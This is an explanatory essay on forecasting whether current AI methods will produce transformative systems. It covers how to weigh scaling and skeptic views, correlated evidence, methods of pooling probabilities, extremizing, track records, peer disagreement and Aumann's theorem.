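The prior affects the combined forecast most, so a forecaster should publish it and show the result for at least one other prior. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the two views' forecasts, 20% and 70%, so no prior or evidence about the paradigm can move it outside that range. Someone who wants to defend a forecast of 90% has to argue that one of the views implies a higher number than its supporters think.

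The skeptics' probability depends both on whether current methods are enough and on how soon a successor could arrive. If a successor picked up where language models stopped, as the essay on new paradigms at Astral Codex Ten predicts, the two views might imply probabilities of 70% and 60%, and the weights given to them would hardly change the combined forecast.

In the shared-cause case, scaling is ahead by 1.5 to 1, so any new result that favors the skeptics by more than 1.5 to 1 would put them ahead. For instance, a failed test that favored them by 2.25 to 1 would reduce both the weight on scaling and the combined forecast to 40%.

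### Evidence with a shared cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each ratio takes the earlier results into account. For two results, E₁ and E₂, and two views, A and B, the combined ratio is:

P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | B) × P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, B)

The second fraction compares how strongly the views predict the second result once the first is known. In the example, games and mathematics might both depend on better reinforcement learning. Both views might then imply a 75% chance of the mathematics result if AI had mastered the games, and 12.5% if it hadn't. Those figures fit the table, since 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50% and 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 25%. On its own, the mathematics result favors scaling by 2 to 1. Once the games result is known, it favors neither view, because 75% / 75% = 1.

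This mistake is easiest to make with benchmarks. If ten rising scores each favor scaling by 1.5 to 1, multiplying the ratios as if the scores were independent gives about 58 to 1. The correction applied earlier to the 2022 tournament's likelihood ratios counts k results with an average correlation of ρ as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten scores count as about 1.8 results, and the combined ratio falls to about 2 to 1. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation even a thousand benchmarks would count as fewer than two independent results.

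The discount also applies to evidence of failure. The agents in the CRUX study and the models in Epoch AI's work tests failed in similar ways, so a skeptic shouldn't count the two results as independent evidence.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but that the gain increases if the person reconsiders from a different premise. A forecaster working alone could therefore make one complete estimate as a defender of scaling, make another as a skeptic on a different day, and average the two.

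### Ways to pool 70% and 10%

Forecasting researchers disagree about how to combine two people's probabilities. Take a defender of scaling who says 70% and a skeptic who says 10%. The plain average, or linear pool, is 40%. The logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of their odds:

√(0.7/0.3 × 0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.51, or a probability of about 34%

The plain average and the logarithmic pool differ much more when one forecast is extreme. If the skeptic said 0.1%, the average would be 35% and the pool under 5%.

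The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for cases where one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. It also points out that the logarithmic pool can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Pooling the odds for each event separately gives 32.5% for each, a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

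The logarithmic pool combines forecasts by averaging their log-odds. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that log-odds measure the strength of evidence, so this averages the experts' evidence. In his example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and another the second, and neither found it. Each expert puts almost no probability on the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The plain average gives the third bed just under 50%, while the logarithmic pool, rescaled to add up to 100%, gives it about 95%. Neyman adds that logarithmic pooling typically does better than plain averaging on real data.

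*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) suggests as a rough rule that linear pooling, the plain average, suits redundant information and logarithmic pooling suits independent sources. The plain average seems right for combining rival views of the paradigm, because the forecaster is unsure which model to trust. The case for logarithmic pooling is stronger when combining forecasts from people who have each weighed both views but have different evidence.

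The plain average can depend on whether the forecaster pools before or after the two people update on new evidence, a weakness that the weighting procedure fixes. Suppose a new result is three times as likely if AI is going to pass the office test as if it isn't. The plain average rises to 67% if the forecaster pools first, but to only 56% if the two people update first, to 87.5% and 25%. The logarithmic pool rises from 34% to 60% in either order.

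The 56% is too low because it keeps the weights equal. The new result was twice as likely on the first person's forecast as on the second's (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4, against 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 = 1.2), so giving the first person twice the weight brings the average back to 67%. Anyone who starts with the plain average therefore needs to reweight the views after every result.

With more than a few forecasts, taking the median limits the effect of extreme forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in a set of forecasting tournaments. With only two forecasts, the median is the same as the mean.

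### Extremizing

Sometimes the right combined forecast is more extreme than any individual forecast. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two people each start with a forecast of 1/2 that the next toss will land heads. If both see the same toss land heads, both move to 2/3, and the right combined forecast is 2/3. If each sees a different toss land heads, each still moves to 2/3, but the right combined forecast is 3/4 because together they have seen two heads.

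Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from the prior. On the log-odds scale, the formula is:

extremized forecast = prior + d × (pooled forecast − prior)

A value of 1 for d changes nothing. Neyman cites a 2014 study in which weights equivalent to d = 2 worked well.

How far to extremize a pooled forecast depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from very different sources need a lot of extremizing, while those from close collaborators need little. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that forecasts from a team of superforecasters often need little or none. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), it can even be right to move the pooled forecast back toward the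 prior when experts share much of their information.

The effect of extremizing depends heavily on the prior. With d = 2, it moves the logarithmic pool of 70% and 10% from 34% down to 21% if the prior is 50%, but up to 70% if the prior is 10%. It moves up in the second case because the skeptic then seems to have found no evidence either way, while the defender of scaling has found a lot. The two camps read the same papers and have no agreed prior, so extremizing in this dispute would mostly add false confidence.

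### Short-run records and long-run trust

Both sides want credit for their successful predictions. There are two arguments for giving it: people can check only short-run results, and some habits, such as being honest about uncertainty, should help over any time span. A forecaster who ignored track records would also have no defense against a confident theory that keeps failing.

Sempere (2023) counters in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people can't practice on questions that take decades to resolve, and that short-run practice may teach them the wrong lessons. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next month but may be a bad one for 2045. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to use the tournament's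 2030 questions to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different long-run views.

A reasonable compromise is to give short-run records partial credit. Suppose a record would favor one forecaster by 4 to 1 if short-run skill carried over completely, and would be irrelevant if none of it did. Someone who sees a 25% chance of complete carryover and a 75% chance of none can use a ratio of roughly 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75.

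A correct short-run prediction should give more credibility to a forecaster's long-run prediction when both came from the same claim. For example, if Richard Sutton correctly predicted that models with fixed parameters would stop improving at a job after a month, that would support his view of the paradigm, but correctly predicting OpenAI's revenue would not.

### How far to defer to people who disagree

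Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) introduces the debate over peers with a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. It seems obvious that the first friend should become much less sure of $43.

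Conciliationists generalize from cases like this. The strictest version of their position, the equal weight view, holds that peers at 70% and 10% should both move to 40%. Conciliationists also hold that a person needs a reason for dismissing a peer that is independent of the disagreement itself. A defender of scaling can't argue that Yann LeCun must be a poor judge of language models because he thinks they are a dead end, but can point to LeCun's failed predictions about them.

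Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* repeats the philosopher Adam Elga's argument for giving peers equal weight. If you assumed you were 70% likely to be right whenever you and a peer disagreed, then after many disagreements you would be extremely confident that you had the better record, without having checked any answers.

Steadfast philosophers think it can be rational to keep your opinion when someone disagrees. Some say that people have evidence they can't fully share, such as an engineer's feel for how a model behaves. Conciliationists answer that the other person has private evidence too. Other steadfast philosophers say that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one opinion.

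Thomas Kelly's objection to equal weight is harder to answer. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports a probability of 30%, but misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference takes them to 80%, although the evidence still supports 30%. Kelly concludes that people should weigh the evidence itself as well as each other's opinions. A conciliationist can reply that a capable person's agreement is evidence too, even when it is misleading.

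Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism, so a strict conciliationist may have to become less confident in it. Justin notes that one critic has written its obituary and another sees "no hope" for it. He defends the view but accepts that philosophers haven't settled whether evidence of our own unreliability should change our beliefs about the original question. If it should, he thinks conciliation probably follows.

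Some people cite Aumann's theorem to argue that honest, rational people can't go on disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

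His example is another coin of unknown bias. Two people start at 1/2 for heads on the next toss, and each privately sees one earlier toss. One sees heads and moves to 2/3, and the other sees tails and moves to 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, both can work out that there has been one head and one tail, so both return to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, one exchange may not bring them to agreement, but repeatedly exchanging updated numbers will. Neyman describes a 2005 result by Scott Aaronson showing that such exchanges quickly bring people close to agreement.

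The conditions are much stricter than they sound, because they include four hidden assumptions that Lederman (2015) identifies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge that the two people share a particular prior, that both update by Bayes' rule, that they learn only true things, and that whenever they know something, they know that they know it. Weakening any of these assumptions can allow lasting disagreement. Aumann observed that people who respect each other still "disagree heartily", and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

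So the theorem is more useful for diagnosing the disagreement between LeCun and Dario Amodei, and it doesn't show that either is irrational. If two people have exchanged all their numbers and reasons and still disagree, they probably started from different priors or don't trust each other's reasoning. An arbiter can ask which it is. If their priors differ, the forecast should show the result under each one. If they distrust each other's reasoning, the arbiter should check both people's records.

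The main danger is double counting. If a skeptic's opinion rests on robot failures already listed as evidence, it shouldn't also count at full strength. A forecaster may still give it a modest likelihood ratio of its own, because an expert's reading of the evidence can reveal something that a list of results leaves out. A forecaster with no independent reason to rank the two camps should keep the prior odds near even, however convincing one side's argument seems.

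### Views that fit every result afterward

Supporters of both views have claimed reasoning models and GPT-6 Astra as successes. A forecaster who uses predictions made in advance doesn't need to add a penalty for this flexibility, because probability theory already includes one. The probabilities of all possible results add up to 100%, so a view that allows for every result can't give each one a high probability.

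A vague view loses support only when a more precise rival turns out to be right. Suppose four results are possible. Under a vague view, each has a 25% chance. Under a precise view, one has a 70% chance and the others have 10% each. If the 70% result happens, the odds shift toward the precise view by a factor of 2.8, and if any other result happens, they shift toward the vague view by a factor of 2.5.

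There is also a good argument for leniency toward the skeptics. The claim that language models can't produce a transformative system could be true and still imply almost nothing about next year's benchmarks. In that case, the forecaster should use the ordinary trend forecast for those benchmarks in the skeptics' model too, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1. Rising or disappointing scores should then do little to change the weight on either view.

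A view that people revise after the fact should get less weight in the forecast. If the skeptics' view had a prior of 50% and came in five equally plausible versions, the one version that fits a surprising result had a prior of only 10%, and forecasters shouldn't add the other four versions' 40% to it. The same applies to the scaling view if its defenders have widened the definition of the current paradigm.

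### When both views missed the same thing

If both views implied a 5% chance of something that then happened, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and their relative weights stay the same. Both should still lose weight to any third view that gave the event a higher chance. Suppose a forecaster had given 45% to each of the two views and 10% to a third, which implied a 40% chance of the event. After the event, the third view's weight should rise to about 47%, and the other two should fall to about 26.5% each.

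| View | Before | Chance of the event | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 45% | 5% | 26% |
| Skeptics | 45% | 5% | 26% |
| Third view | 10% | 40% | 47% |

Both original views lose a lot of weight, but only because the forecaster had reserved some weight for a third view. A forecaster with just two models should therefore reserve perhaps 10% for "neither" and spread it across a wide range of outcomes.

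Forecasters have often been wrong together, as when top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Alexander thinks that otherwise reliable forecasting methods seem to fail in AI, but notes that some experts don't see a problem. They have a point, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and several misses in mathematics may all reflect a single surprise.

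The best response is to correct both models where they failed. If both underestimated progress on problems with checkable answers, both should now predict faster progress on them. Raising every forecast by the same amount would be a mistake, because forecasts of AI's effects on work have often been too high.

### Other common mistakes

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. This result is one piece of evidence, and the 76% is neither the chance that scaling will fail nor the weight the skeptics' view should get. Suppose such a majority had an 80% chance of appearing if the skeptics are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. The survey would then favor their view by 2 to 1, and someone who started at even odds would give it a probability of 67%.

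Before averaging forecasts, a forecaster should convert them all to the same outcome, date and conditions. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, and another gives a 5% chance that AI will double economic growth by then. The average, 32.5%, is not a forecast of either outcome, and the two people may not disagree. If the first person thinks doubled growth has an 8% chance given such AI and almost none without it, their forecast for doubled growth is also about 5%.

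**Leaving out a third possibility.** Governments or companies could deliberately slow AI development, or shortages of chips, power or money could limit computation. The scaling view could be right about what more computation would do and still fail as a forecast because nobody supplies it. Suppose the 50% in the shared-cause case assumes that neither happens. If there is a 15% chance of a slowdown or a shortage, and only a 10% chance that AI would pass the office test in that case, the forecast becomes:

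0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 10% = 44%

A slowdown would also change how to interpret the result. If AI failed the office test after a two-year pause in training, that would be weak evidence against the scaling view, because nobody would have done the scaling.
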